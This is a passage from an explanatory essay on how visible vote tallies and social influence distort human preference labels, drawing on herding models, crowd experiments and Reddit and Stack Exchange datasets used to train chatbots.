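| w | Value of 5 labels | Value of 100 labels | Value of 10,000 labels | Growth in votes that halves an early error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 10,000 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 53 | 5,030 | 2.5 times |
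| 0.5 | 2.2 | 19 | 1,020 | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 5 | 45 | 16 times |

The last column follows from an equation in Franchini's review, which implies that the gap between s and p shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1 − w). If w is 0.75 and the first ten raters misread the guidelines, the error in the tally will still be half its original size after about 160 votes.

For a pair with only five labels, the loss at w = 0.25 is modest, but the labels will look more certain than they are. When raters are evenly divided, five labels are unanimous 6% of the time if they are independent and 15% of the time if w = 0.25.

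### When more labels stop helping

Raters might reasonably trust a tally of 800 to 200 more than one of 8 to 2. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, model this by letting w rise as votes accumulate. They prove that herding leaves A's share statistically unbiased, meaning that its average across worlds still equals p, however many votes there are.

But a developer usually has only one world. If w approaches 1 quickly enough, each world settles at its own value, and collecting more labels won't bring it to p. This happens, for example, if the nth rater gives a weight of only 1/n to their own opinion. A's share is then an unbiased but inconsistent estimate of p. Once a tally has drifted too high or too low, it also pulls later votes in the same direction, so later labels are biased given the earlier ones.

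Knyazev and Oosterhuis simulated an item that 40% of users truly liked. Without herding, 90% of runs were within 5 percentage points of the truth after fewer than 300 ratings, and within 1 point after about 8,000. When w gradually rose to 0.4, reaching 5 points took more than 1,000 ratings and reaching 1 point took more than 33,000. The increase from 8,000 to 33,000 is not far from the fivefold increase that n(1 − 2w) implies. When w rose to 0.9, runs were still off by more than 5 points after a million ratings.

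A developer who knew the weights could try to remove the tally's influence from each label. Knyazev and Oosterhuis tested two ways of subtracting that influence and a third method based on maximum likelihood. With the weaker herding, none of them clearly beat a simple average. With the stronger herding, all three reached the true value much sooner, although subtraction made the estimates noisier for roughly the first thousand ratings. Most of the improvement disappeared when the weights had to be estimated from data.

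Whether herding leaves the average unbiased also depends on who follows the tally. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, show that the long-run average moves away from the true average if people who are easier to influence have different tastes from the rest. They study ratings on a continuous scale, but their algebra also works for a choice between two answers if a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0.

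Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A and follow the tally half the time, while the other 40% prefer B and never follow it. If A's share of the earlier votes is s, the next rater chooses A with probability 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5s), or 0.3 + 0.3s. A's share therefore settles at about 43%, where this probability equals s, although 60% of raters prefer A. The tally has improved the label if B's supporters hold firm because only they checked the facts, but if they are just more stubborn, it has given their preference extra weight.

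Averaging can even produce more than one possible outcome if the weight a rater gives the tally depends on both the rater's own view and the tally. Kontalexi and colleagues simulated the same 10,000 people, with polarised opinions, arriving in different orders. The average rating settled at either of two widely separated values.

### Raters whose preferences the tally multiplies

Under averaging, the tally works like a second opinion. It could instead magnify the advantage that an answer already has. Let q be the fraction of raters who would choose an answer alone, and suppose the next rater chooses it with a probability proportional to

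q × s^λ

where λ is the strength of the influence. At λ = 0 the tally has no effect, and at λ = 1 doubling an answer's share doubles its chances relative to the others.

The shares settle when each answer's share s is proportional to its q × s^λ. Dividing by s^λ shows that s^(1 − λ) is proportional to q, so s is proportional to q^(1/(1 − λ)).

Suppose raters choosing alone would split 40, 30, 20 and 10% among four answers, as in the earlier example with a Gini coefficient of 0.25. At λ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so we square each share and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The shares become about 53, 30, 13 and 3%, and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.42. At λ = 0.75 the exponent is 4. The best answer then gets 72% of the votes, the worst gets 0.3%, and the Gini coefficient is 0.59.

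Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) that for λ between 0 and 1, the shares converge to these values whatever happens early on. The result requires every option to start with some share, because under the formula an option with no votes can never get one.

All worlds would therefore agree eventually, but their shares would stay more concentrated than if raters had chosen independently. The winner's share in every world would overstate how strongly people preferred it, but a developer who found the same winner in several worlds might conclude that showing tallies was harmless.

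At λ = 1, the best option's share of choices eventually approaches 100%. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2015) prove this in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* for a market that lists products in order of quality. If two products are equally good and equally visible, the market behaves like a Pólya urn.

This result is of little use for predicting how labels would behave in practice, because the takeover is very slow. Suppose two answers start with ten votes each, and 60% of raters would choose the better one without seeing earlier votes. Franchini's equation for the average path implies that the better answer would reach a 90% share only after about 8,000 votes in total. With a few dozen labels, its lead would depend mostly on luck and the difference in quality.

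When λ is greater than 1, an early leader can win even if it is worse. Maldonado and colleagues prove that market shares still converge, and that outcomes in which several options survive are unstable under certain conditions. One option therefore usually ends up with the whole market, and early events determine which one.

With the same two answers and λ = 2, the tipping point for the worse answer is 60%, above which its lead tends to grow. If both answers start with one vote, the first new rater has a 40% chance of choosing the worse answer, which would give it 67% of the votes. Later votes could still bring it back below the tipping point, but the odds would then favour it. For this family of curves, van de Rijt's condition for lock-in can hold only if λ is above 1 or the answers are equally good.

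### What the market models leave out

Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and their colleagues developed these theorems for trial-offer markets, where customers try a product before deciding whether to buy it, as MusicLab's visitors did with songs. Popularity and screen position affect only what a customer tries. Once tried, each product has a fixed chance of being bought, called its quality. Multiplying the chances of these two steps gives the chance that the next purchase goes to a particular product, which is the source of the formula q × s^λ.

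In these models, a tally therefore influences choices only through exposure, so it would have no effect on the labels if raters read both answers, whatever the value of λ. The multiplicative curve can describe raters only if the tally also changes their verdicts or leads them to skim one of the answers.

The market models also assume that the organiser can learn each product's quality without distortion. In *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015) simulated 20,000 plays in a market of 50 songs. Success was much less predictable when songs were ranked by downloads alone than when the ranking also used estimates of their quality and appeal. The second ranking usually identified the best song, though it also made downloads more unequal. They estimated quality from downloads per play, which popularity doesn't affect in their model.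 A labelling project has no such separate measure, because it collects labels in order to measure quality.

The MusicLab simulation by Krumme and colleagues is a trial-offer urn, in which the chance that the next play goes to song i is

V_i(αA_i + D_i) / Σ_j V_j(αA_j + D_j)

Here V is the visibility of the song's position on the screen, A is the appeal of its title, and D is its number of downloads so far. The sum in the denominator covers all 48 songs. The appeals add up to 1, so α acts like a number of imaginary downloads divided among the songs in proportion to their appeal. The larger α is, the more real downloads it takes for the counts to matter.

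Krumme and colleagues chose α = 200 for experiment 2, where the site sorted songs by popularity. The simulated Gini coefficient was 0.52, compared with 0.51 in the real worlds, and unpredictability was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.27. For experiment 1, which showed songs in a shuffled grid, they chose α = 900. The fit was worse, with a simulated Gini coefficient of 0.40 and a real one of 0.35. If we ignore position, after 1,000 downloads the counts would carry 83% of the weight in experiment 2 and 53% in experiment 1.

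The close fit for experiment 2 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Krumme and colleagues chose α to match these same measures. Still, it is harder to match both measures at once than to match one. A plain Pólya urn with 48 equally good songs and one starting vote each would have an average Gini coefficient of 0.49, also close to the real figure, but its unpredictability would be 2.1 points, which is much too high.

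Without the differences in position and quality, the formula of Krumme and colleagues is linear averaging with w = D/(α + D), where D now stands for all downloads so far. This weight approaches 1 as D grows. If raters judged pairs of answers this way, their votes would follow a Pólya urn that starts with α votes, split according to the raters' independent preferences. The tally would then never be worth more than α + 1 independent labels. With α = 200, 10,000 labels would be worth about 197 independent ones.

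### How to tell which curve raters follow

A finished tally is not enough to tell averaging from multiplication. As Franchini explains, the changes in a share over time can reveal the response curve over the range the share passes through, but a share that has settled reveals only one point on it. Small movements around that point don't help much either. When w and λ are equal, the two curves have the same slope there, so raters would respond to those movements almost identically under either model.

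A more direct approach is to show different tallies for the same pair to randomly chosen raters, and to have another group judge it without any tally. Suppose 80% of the group without a tally choose the better answer. With w and λ both set to 0.5, the two curves predict the following:

| Share shown for the better answer | Choose it under averaging | Choose it under multiplication |
|---|---|---|
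| 5% | 43% | 48% |
| 20% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 88% | 95% |

An even tally is especially useful for distinguishing multiplication from averaging. Under multiplication, it leaves the choice at 80% whatever λ is, because it multiplies both answers' chances by the same amount, while under averaging it pulls the choice towards 50%. A tally that matches the independent result, here 80%, changes nothing under averaging but increases support for the better answer under multiplication.

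Reliably distinguishing 80% support from 65% takes about 140 verdicts with the even tally and 140 without a tally. If w were 0.1, the even tally would lower support to 77%, and each group would need about 3,000 verdicts.

The experiment should also vary the size of the tally while keeping the share fixed, such as 8 to 2, 80 to 20 and 800 to 200. If raters follow the larger tallies more closely, additional labels may add very little information. Showing 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 would test whether raters' choices jump when the lead changes. According to Gelastopoulos and colleagues, a large enough jump there would by itself show that lock-in is possible. To rule lock-in out, researchers would need to know the curve at every share above 50% for the inferior answer.

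Researchers would also need to know whether the raters who follow tallies have different preferences from those who don't. They could find out by asking each rater to judge some pairs without a tally and others with one.

Influence is harder to estimate from tallies that develop naturally. Knyazev and Oosterhuis simulated 20 parallel groups that each gave 100 ratings to one item, then tried to estimate the weight users placed on their own opinions. The true weight fell towards 0.10 as ratings accumulated, but the fitted curve levelled off at 0.33.

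## Experiments in which people see both options before choosing

Visitors to MusicLab chose which songs to play, so we can't cleanly tell from their downloads whether the counts changed anyone's opinion. Experiments that show everyone both options largely remove this problem, because unless people skim, any effect the counts have is on their judgment. The size of this effect varies between experiments, and much of the variation seems to depend on how close the two options are and how easily people can tell which is better.

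### A false lead that disappeared

Besides reanalyzing MusicLab, van de Rijt reports a new experiment with 5,068 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each worker answered seven questions by choosing between two options. Four questions were about taste (houseware, wallpaper, modern art and music), and one was a visual puzzle with a correct answer. The other two, about movie stars running for president and about environmental measures, involved both taste and expertise. Everyone earned a dollar whatever they answered, and the software shuffled the questions and the positions of the options.

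One group saw no vote counts. A much larger group saw a vote count and a bar for each option, and van de Rijt set the starting values to favor the option that fewer people chose without counts. That option started with 100 to 138 fictional votes, about 93% of the total, and the other started with 7 to 9. The software then added real votes as they came in.

About half of the first 100 people in the rigged group chose A, compared with 31 to 41% of people who saw no counts. The next 100 chose A somewhat less often, and on every question most of those who came later chose B. By the end, B had a majority on all seven questions, even counting the fictional votes. Van de Rijt reports 27,859 choices, which matches about seven choices for each of the roughly 4,000 people in these two groups.

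His appendix describes two smaller groups. One saw accurate counts that started at zero, and the other saw rigged counts, with popularity also affecting which options people saw. The table shows the percentage of people in each group who chose A.

| Question | No counts | Honest counts | Rigged counts | Rigged counts and exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | 40.2 | 44.8 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Houseware | 38.3 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 42.4 |
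| Music | 40.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Modern art | 37.6 | 43.5 | 40.2 | 34.6 |
| Visual puzzle | 31.2 | 33.1 | 33.7 | 40.8 |
| Green ideas | 31.0 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 55.1 |
| Elections | 39.6 | 37.4 | 42.6 | 53.6 |
| Average | 36.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 44.5 |
| People | 529 | 534 | 3,457 | 550 |

The group that saw honest counts most resembles a labelling project that shows a running tally. On average, its choices were no more concentrated than those of people who saw no counts. A's share averaged 36.9% in both groups, which gives an average Gini coefficient of 0.13. The groups differed significantly on only one question, green ideas, where A's share was 31.0% without counts and 23.5% with them. On that question, the counts seem to have widened the lead of the option people already preferred.

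The counts may have influenced people even though the average didn't change. If raters average the tally with their own view, each option's expected share stays the same, but its actual share becomes less predictable. The table contains a slight hint of this. Across the seven questions, A's share with honest counts differed from its share without counts by an average of 3.5 percentage points, in either direction, whereas two independent groups of this size would typically differ by about 2.4 points by chance. The unchanged average fits less well with the multiplicative model, because even a modest influence of λ = 0.3 would eventually push A from 37% to about 32%.

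The rigged group's results show roughly how much weight people put on the tally. Under averaging, a weight of 0.2 would lead about 46% of the first 100 people and 39% of the whole group to choose A. A weight of 0.3 would raise those figures to 51% and 40%. In the experiment, about half of the first 100 people and 38.8% of the whole group chose A, so the weight was probably between 0.2 and 0.3.

### What happened when the false lead lasted

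In the fourth group, the software linked each new choice to two randomly selected earlier ones, which could include the fictional votes. If both were for the same option, the software recorded another vote for that option without asking anyone. If they differed, a real person saw both options and the vote counts, then chose.

Suppose A's share so far is s, and a fraction f of the people who get a real choice pick A. The next recorded vote then goes to A with probability

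s² + 2s(1 − s)f

This is higher than s only if f is above one half. More than half of the real people chose A on two questions, elections and green ideas, and van de Rijt counts both as lock-in. The other five questions would eventually have recovered, but very slowly. If 40% of real people chose A, A's share of the recorded votes would still be nearly 90% after 550 of them had chosen.

This group also gives a better measure of the judgment effect than the main experiment, because the counts stayed lopsided while real people were choosing. With counts shown, A did only 1.2 points better on average than without them on the four questions of taste, but 16 points better on the other three. If preference labels behave the same way, a tally would matter much less when raters choose between two poems than when they choose between two explanations of a tax rule.

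The sample is small for such a sharp division, and one question, green ideas, accounts for half of the 16 points. But Gelastopoulos and colleagues found a similar pattern in a wider set of data. They estimated how much an option's support jumps when it takes the lead. The jump was largest on geometry questions, which required expertise, and smaller on visual puzzles, which didn't. It also seemed smaller on matters of taste.

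### What the experiment leaves open

Van de Rijt ran only one sequence per question in each group, so the experiment can't measure unpredictability directly. The group with honest counts was also small. Its results make an average shift of more than two or three points unlikely, but a five-point effect on a single question could easily have gone unnoticed.

Van de Rijt wanted questions whose two options were hard to choose between, because counts then have more room to influence people. But he also needed to know which option was inferior. He started with 12 questions and kept the seven for which the option that led in a pilot study also led clearly among people who saw no counts. This probably removed some of the closest pairs, where a false lead would have been hardest to reverse. The splits for the remaining pairs ranged from 59–41 to 69–31, so none was very one-sided.

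Workers could also take in each option quickly. Having to read two long answers would have given them more reason to trust the tally and skim. They lost no money or future work by disagreeing with the majority.

Other people's opinions can influence how people judge an option even when they have plenty of time with it. In *An experimental study of opinion influenceability*, Grabowicz, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2015) asked more than a thousand people to watch whole YouTube videos and say whether they liked them, and controlled which real comments appeared below each video. People who had read mainly positive comments were about 20 percentage points more likely to give a favourable opinion than those who had read mainly negative ones. A bare count would probably have less influence, because comments can give reasons and, in a preliminary test, influenced opinions more than other kinds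 of feedback did. Participants also judged one video at a time rather than comparing two.

### Asch's lines, urns and wine

Van de Rijt compares his results with earlier experiments that gave an option false or accidental popularity. For each experiment, he plots how popular the option appeared against how often the next person chose it, because lock-in requires the rate of choosing it to be at least as high as its apparent popularity.

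Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the best known of these. A participant heard five to eight of Asch's accomplices say which of three lines matched another in length, then gave their own answer. The correct answer was obvious. When every accomplice gave the same wrong answer, participants also gave it 37% of the time. When one person gave the right answer, this fell to 9%. A chain of real participants would therefore return to the correct answer very quickly. Later replications mostly found less conformity than Asch did.

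Asch's lines are an extreme case of a clear pair. The equivalent in a preference task might be one answer that addresses the prompt and one that is gibberish. Some raters might go along with a unanimous wrong majority, but most of them would not if even one earlier rater had dissented.

Goeree and colleagues (2007) tested the opposite case, in which people had only weak evidence of their own. Groups of 20 or 40 people guessed which of two urns a computer was drawing from. One urn contained more red balls and the other more blue. Each person saw one ball in private and all the earlier guesses in order, and earned money for a correct guess. In theory, a rational person should ignore their own ball once several earlier guesses agree, and this can lead the whole group to keep guessing the wrong urn.

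People gave their own ball more weight than they should have. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of people guessed wrong, and when about 64% were wrong, 57% did. The share of wrong guesses fell in both cases, so the error would not sustain itself, but in the second case it fell by only 7 points. Recovery would be slow, and a group of 20 or 40 people could easily finish guessing before it was complete.

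Willer and colleagues (2009) tested both a close choice and a clear one. Participants tasted three samples of the same wine, the third with vinegar added, after seeing false ratings attributed to four earlier tasters. The false ratings all put the first wine above the identical second one, and 66% of participants also preferred the first, counting ties as half. On the same basis, 88% of the false ratings favoured the vinegary wine over the second, but only 17% of participants did.

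Van de Rijt concludes from these and other studies that false leads usually correct themselves. That seems right for large leads and for pairs in which one option is clearly better. But most of these experiments tested how people respond when 90 or 100% of earlier choices favour one option. They show little about what happens when the count is 52 to 48, and a worse option can also keep a narrow lead.

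### Quiz questions that few people can answer

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from two-choice quizzes. Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011), in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, put 120 questions to two groups of 52 students at Hokkaido University. One question was whether a mosquito or a honeybee beats its wings faster. The students answered one after another. Each answered a question alone, then again after seeing the previous student's answer, then again after seeing the previous five students' answers, and so on, up to the answers of everyone before them.

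In Mori and colleagues' experiment, students' answers became much more concentrated when they saw accurate counts of earlier choices. When students answered alone, only 13 of the 240 sequences (120 questions in each of two groups) ended with more than about 85% choosing the same answer. When they saw all the earlier choices, 124 did. The average Gini coefficient, estimated from the midpoints of the bands in which the results are reported, rose from about 0.16 to 0.32. The maximum for two options is 0.5. In van de Rijt's experiment, the Gini coefficient didn't rise.

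The extra agreement usually favoured the correct answer, but on close questions it often didn't:

| Correct when answering alone | Sequences | Wrong majority after seeing all counts |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55% | 43 | 16 (37%) |
| 55 to 65% | 46 | 9 (20%) |
| 65 to 75% | 45 | 2 (4%) |
| Above 75% | 46 | 0 |

Some sequences in the first row had a wrong majority even without counts, but none in the other three rows did. When one answer would win at least three quarters of independent votes, the counts exaggerated its lead but never changed the winner. For pairs closer than 65 to 35, the counts sometimes reversed the result.

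Honest counts had a much larger effect here than in van de Rijt's experiment, most likely because students who didn't know an answer had nothing else to go on, whereas someone choosing between two bowls can consult their own taste. The repeated questioning may also have contributed, since asking people the same thing several times, with more information about others each time, could suggest that they ought to change their answer.

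Some of the wrong majorities also might not have lasted. *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model* (2012) fits a model to similar quizzes with groups of 31 people. In that model, a correct and a wrong majority can both be stable only if more than about 93% of people are guessing. If guessers are right half the time, fewer than about 53% of people would then answer correctly on their own. Above that level, a wrong majority would eventually disappear, but perhaps not within the few votes that a labelling project collects.

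### Better individual answers and worse majorities

*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), by Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt, reaches a less optimistic conclusion than van de Rijt's earlier article. According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, EUI, groups of 10 to 14 people in a laboratory answered 30 questions with two possible answers each. They answered in turn, either with or without seeing how many earlier participants had chosen each answer.

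For the main analysis, Frey and van de Rijt used the 25 questions that most people got right on their own. The table of sessions in their *Appendix to “Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd”* shows that independent groups reached a correct majority 179 times out of 200, while groups that saw counts of earlier choices did so only 160 times. But the counts made individual answers more accurate.

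In *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, Yang and Grenier use an example of three groups of three to explain how copying can make more individuals right but fewer majorities right. When people answer alone, two of the three people in each group are right, so six of the nine individuals and all three majorities are right. When people copy each other, everyone in the first two groups, which already had right majorities, gets the right answer. In the third group, a person who is wrong speaks first and persuades another. Seven of the nine individuals are now right, but only two of the three majorities are.

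This matters for preference labels because developers often keep only the majority verdict for each pair. Showing raters a tally of earlier choices might make them individually more accurate, as measured against an answer key, but still leave more errors in the final dataset. Matters of taste have no answer key, so the equivalent of an error is a majority for the answer that fewer people would have chosen alone.

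In a second experiment, run online, some groups had 15 people and others had 100. In the groups of 100, early mistakes on easy questions disappeared, but wrong majorities on difficult questions showed no tendency to correct themselves. The appendix analyses a simple model in which such errors can last if influence is strong enough. At the average strength that Frey and van de Rijt assumed in their simulations, a question that 70% of people would get right alone has one stable outcome, in which nearly everyone is right. If 60% would get it right alone, a group can settle either above 95% correct or at about 19% correct. But the average influence they estimated from real answers was about 40 to 60% as strong. At that strength, any question that most people get right alone has a single stable outcome in the model, with the right answer ahead. The lasting errors online may therefore have been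 slow to correct, or the model may leave something out, such as a jump in support for whichever answer is ahead.

People also relied more on longer tallies. Frey and van de Rijt estimated that an increase in the share of correct earlier answers from 25% to 75% multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.3 for the first 50 people in a group of 100, and by about 6.5 for the last 50. The effect of earlier answers was about a third weaker (measured in log odds) in groups paid only for their own accuracy than in groups with a mixed reward scheme.

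Showing counts can also lead a group to the correct answer on a question that most people get wrong. In the groups of 100, the majority was correct on 9% of such questions when people voted independently and on 30% when they could see the counts. The groups of 15 showed no such improvement. The improvement would be welcome for factual labels, but if the aim is to record preferences, both kinds of reversal make the result depend more on who happened to vote first.

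Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed the online experiment, van de Rijt's, and a political experiment by Macy and colleagues. In the political experiment, participants learned only whether Democrats or Republicans had supported a statement more. For each question, Gelastopoulos and colleagues compared the jump in support at an even split with the gap between the options when people chose independently. When the jump was larger than the gap, the option with less independent support won in at least one group on 28 of 29 questions. When the jump was smaller, this happened on only 5 of 26.

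Some of these wins could occur without social influence. If 54% of people prefer B, an independent group of 100 will still produce a majority for A about one time in five, so at least one such group out of ten is likely. Chance less easily explains why the option with less independent support won 103 of 280 groups when the jump was larger than the gap, but only 8 of 249 otherwise. In van de Rijt's experiment, the clearest jumps were about 5 to 17 points, while the gaps between options were 19 to 38 points. His finding that all seven false leads disappeared therefore does not rule out lock-in on closer or harder pairs.

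### A "most popular" label on a random answer

In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) separated the quality of two answers from their popularity by assigning popularity at random. The questions were numerical, such as how many dots were in a picture or how much larger one shape was than another. Of about 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers, a third gave their own estimates. The others chose the better of two randomly generated answers, shown one above the other. Half of these workers saw no popularity information, and the rest were told that the top answer was the most popular.

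People chose the top answer 52% of the time without the label and 59% of the time with it. The researchers always put the label on the top answer, so we don't know whether it would have worked as well on the bottom one.

To explain the choices, Burghardt and colleagues assume that a person guesses at random with probability r. Otherwise, the person picks the top answer regardless of quality with probability p, or else picks whichever answer is closer to their own estimate. If s is the chance that the top answer is closer, the chance of choosing it is

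r/2 + (1 − r)[p + (1 − p)s]

The label raised p from 0.05 to 0.21 but lowered r from 0.28 to 0.08, so some people who would otherwise have clicked at random may have clicked on the popular answer instead. That would be worse for a labelling project. Random clicks add noise, but they fall equally on both answers and don't change which one is ahead on average, whereas careless raters who follow a label all favour the same answer.

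Burghardt and colleagues then simulated a site that always puts the answer with more votes on top. If the worse answer gets ahead, it also gains the advantage of the top position. The better answer is certain to recover only if the chance that it is closer to a person's own estimate is greater than

1/(2(1 − p))

When p is 0.21, this threshold is 63%. That corresponds to the better answer winning about 59% of ordinary votes without a label, which include some random guesses. The pairs in van de Rijt's experiment were at or above that level, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

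The threshold depends heavily on difficulty. On questions about lengths and areas, p was about 0.15 and the threshold was 59%. On dot-counting questions, p was about 0.36 and the threshold was 78%. With a threshold that high, an answer that most people would recognise as better could still remain in second place.

The researchers simulated these rankings rather than observing them. Real participants saw a label that had nothing to do with earlier votes, and no real sequence of votes settled permanently on one option. The simulation also assumes that the label has the same effect however narrow the lead is, which suits a badge on the current favourite better than a display of both vote counts.

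Part of the damage may be reversible. Burghardt and colleagues tested an algorithm that adjusts each vote for the answer's position when the vote was cast, then ranks the answers by inferred quality. In simulations it did at least as well as ranking by popularity, and often better after 20 to 50 votes. The algorithm needs an estimate of p, which a project could get by randomly assigning positions and labels for some of its raters.

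### Whether people answer in turn or all at once

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions with numerical answers and had them estimate each answer five times. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw all of the others' estimates, and a control group saw neither. Groups were fairly accurate at first, but seeing other people's estimates narrowed the range of opinion so much that the researchers thought it undermined the wisdom of the crowd.

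Lorenz and colleagues studied estimates, so their experiment had no close or clear pairs. Its nearest equivalent in preference data is a rating scale. Suppose that five raters working alone would score an answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. If they see each other's scores and all move towards 3 or 4, the average may hardly change, but the developer can no longer tell that they disagreed. The loss matters more for close pairs than for clear ones, because raters disagree more on close pairs and their disagreement is the most useful information in those ratings.

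Farrell replied in the same journal later that year. The main objection is in the reply's title, "Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd" (listed in the references of *The Crowd Classification Problem*). The two positions can both be true, because people can move closer to the truth while their errors become more alike.

Becker (2018) argues in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that influence can also improve the group's average. In two experiments, people made estimates before and after seeing what others thought. The average could improve if everyone was connected to the same number of people, but if a few people were much better connected than the rest, the group's accuracy depended on how accurate those few were. A labelling project in which everyone sees a senior reviewer's verdict is more like the second case.

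In the studies by Lorenz and by Becker, people answered on their own before seeing anyone else's answers. Becker and colleagues later used the same order for questions with two possible answers. According to Yang and Grenier, Becker's group found that social influence made groups more accurate if more than half of the members were right at first, and less accurate if fewer than half were. The effect shrank when a group was evenly divided or already close to unanimous. Showing everyone the first-round result would therefore mostly strengthen the existing majority on a clear pair and do little on average on a very close one.

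The results differ when people vote in turn, because the majority among the first few voters isn't yet representative. Yang and Grenier compared results on questions that 40 to 60% of people answered correctly alone. In the sequential experiments by Mori and by Frey and van de Rijt, groups that saw counts of earlier answers tended to split into two clusters, one mostly right and the other mostly wrong. In Becker's experiment, where everyone revised their answers simultaneously, the groups formed a single cluster, which may be partly because they revised only twice. In Yang and Grenier's simulation, two clusters also appeared when simultaneous revisions continued for 100 rounds.

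Yang and Grenier reproduced the sequential results with a model in which people give more weight to the tally as the number of earlier votes grows. About three earlier votes counted as much as a person's own judgment in the laboratory experiments, compared with about twelve online. If five raters judged a pair in turn, the fifth would give the four earlier votes a weight of 57% under the laboratory figure and 24% under the online one.

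These figures come from simulations that broadly match the results, so they are less reliable than direct estimates. They describe factual questions that many people found hard, and they can't apply everywhere. In van de Rijt's experiment, the tallies started at more than 100 votes. Even the online figure would give those tallies a weight of about 90%, but people seem to have given them no more than about 30%.

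## Votes shown on answer sites and votes hidden in model arenas

Laboratory quizzes show how people respond to a tally, but developers don't train chatbots on quiz answers. They do train them on votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where voters see the running score beside each answer. They also use votes from model arenas, where visitors choose between two answers without seeing a score or the models' names.

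### How scores become preference pairs

Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments in 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, law and physics. Both comments in a pair reply to the same question, and the label marks the one Reddit users collectively preferred. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Nobody compared the two comments directly, and someone who upvoted one may never have seen the other.

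Comments posted early have longer to collect votes, so a higher score alone doesn't show that people preferred a comment. The Stanford team therefore keeps a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. For example, the team keeps a pair if a comment posted at noon has 40 points and one posted at two o'clock has 60, but drops it if the scores are reversed.

The dataset card contradicts itself. Its list of rules requires the preferred comment to have been written "no later than" the other. This is almost certainly a slip, because the card's introduction gives the opposite rule, and a data field records how many seconds after the other comment the preferred one was written. The same wording appears in the card for *SHP-2*, Stanford NLP's larger successor to the dataset, which adds Stack Exchange. But in that card's sample record, the preferred answer, with 5 points, was posted more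 than six hours after the other, which has 2 points.

The timestamp rule removes the advantage of extra time, but not every advantage in exposure. By default, Reddit puts comments with the best ratio of upvotes to downvotes first. Suppose two comments are equally good, and 10% of the people who see either one upvote it. The earlier comment gets 10 upvotes from its first 100 readers. The later one then gets a few quick upvotes and moves above it. Another 1,000 people see the later comment, but only 300 of them scroll down to the earlier one. The later comment ends up with about 100 upvotes and the earlier one with 40, so SHP records a clear preference for the later comment even though readers like both equally.

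The rule may also introduce its own distortion. Long answers take longer to write, so they tend to arrive later, and SHP keeps a pair only if the later answer won. Even if voters didn't care about length, the winners in the dataset could be longer on average than the losers.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early Anthropic paper, uses a different method to build 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange. An answer's score is the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to the nearest whole number, with an extra point if the person who asked the question accepted it. An answer with a negative vote total scores −1. The researchers then paired two answers to the same question that had different scores.

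The rounding gives every answer with 5 to 10 upvotes a score of 3 and every answer with 11 to 21 a score of 4. If early upvotes gained by chance raised a popular answer's total by 25%, its score would change only about a third of the time. But the formula doesn't adjust for when people posted their answers. The same paper describes 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments in which the comment with more upvotes is labeled as preferred. It gives no rule about posting time for these either, so being posted earlier could decide those labels too. Anthropic trained on both sets first, then on smaller sets of preferences closer to the intended task.

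| Rule | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The later comment must have the higher score (SHP) | The winner's extra time to collect votes | Early luck, position on the page, influence of visible scores |
| Each comment must have at least 2 points (SHP) | Comments without a net upvote, which few people may have seen | Unequal exposure among the rest |
| At most 50 comments per post (SHP) | Domination of the dataset by a few huge threads | Repeated wins by one lucky comment |
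| Rounded logarithm of upvotes (Anthropic) | Many small leads | Head starts, position, influence of visible scores |

Repeated wins matter because labels from one thread share their errors. A thread with 50 comments can produce up to 1,225 pairs, and one comment could win up to 49 of them. If that comment rose by luck, the dataset contains up to 49 wrong or exaggerated labels. A developer who treated each pair as separate evidence would be far too confident in the labels.

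The Stanford team recommends two further filters for training on SHP. One keeps only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score, and the other takes at most five pairs from each post. Applying both filters to cooking questions improved a model's predictions of test labels when the scores were fairly close (a ratio below 3.5). This result is encouraging, but the test labels come from the same public votes, so a model could also score well by learning what Reddit's voting system rewards. The twofold filter would also keep the hypothetical pair above, where position alone produced a ratio of about 2.5.

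Neither recipe has a rule that removes the influence of visible scores. According to the Stanford card, that influence remains, and models trained on SHP may not generalise to settings where people vote independently.

### What one early vote does

Good comments attract high scores anyway, so testing whether a visible score changes later votes requires assigning part of that score at random. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, did this on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 new comments one artificial upvote and others one artificial downvote.

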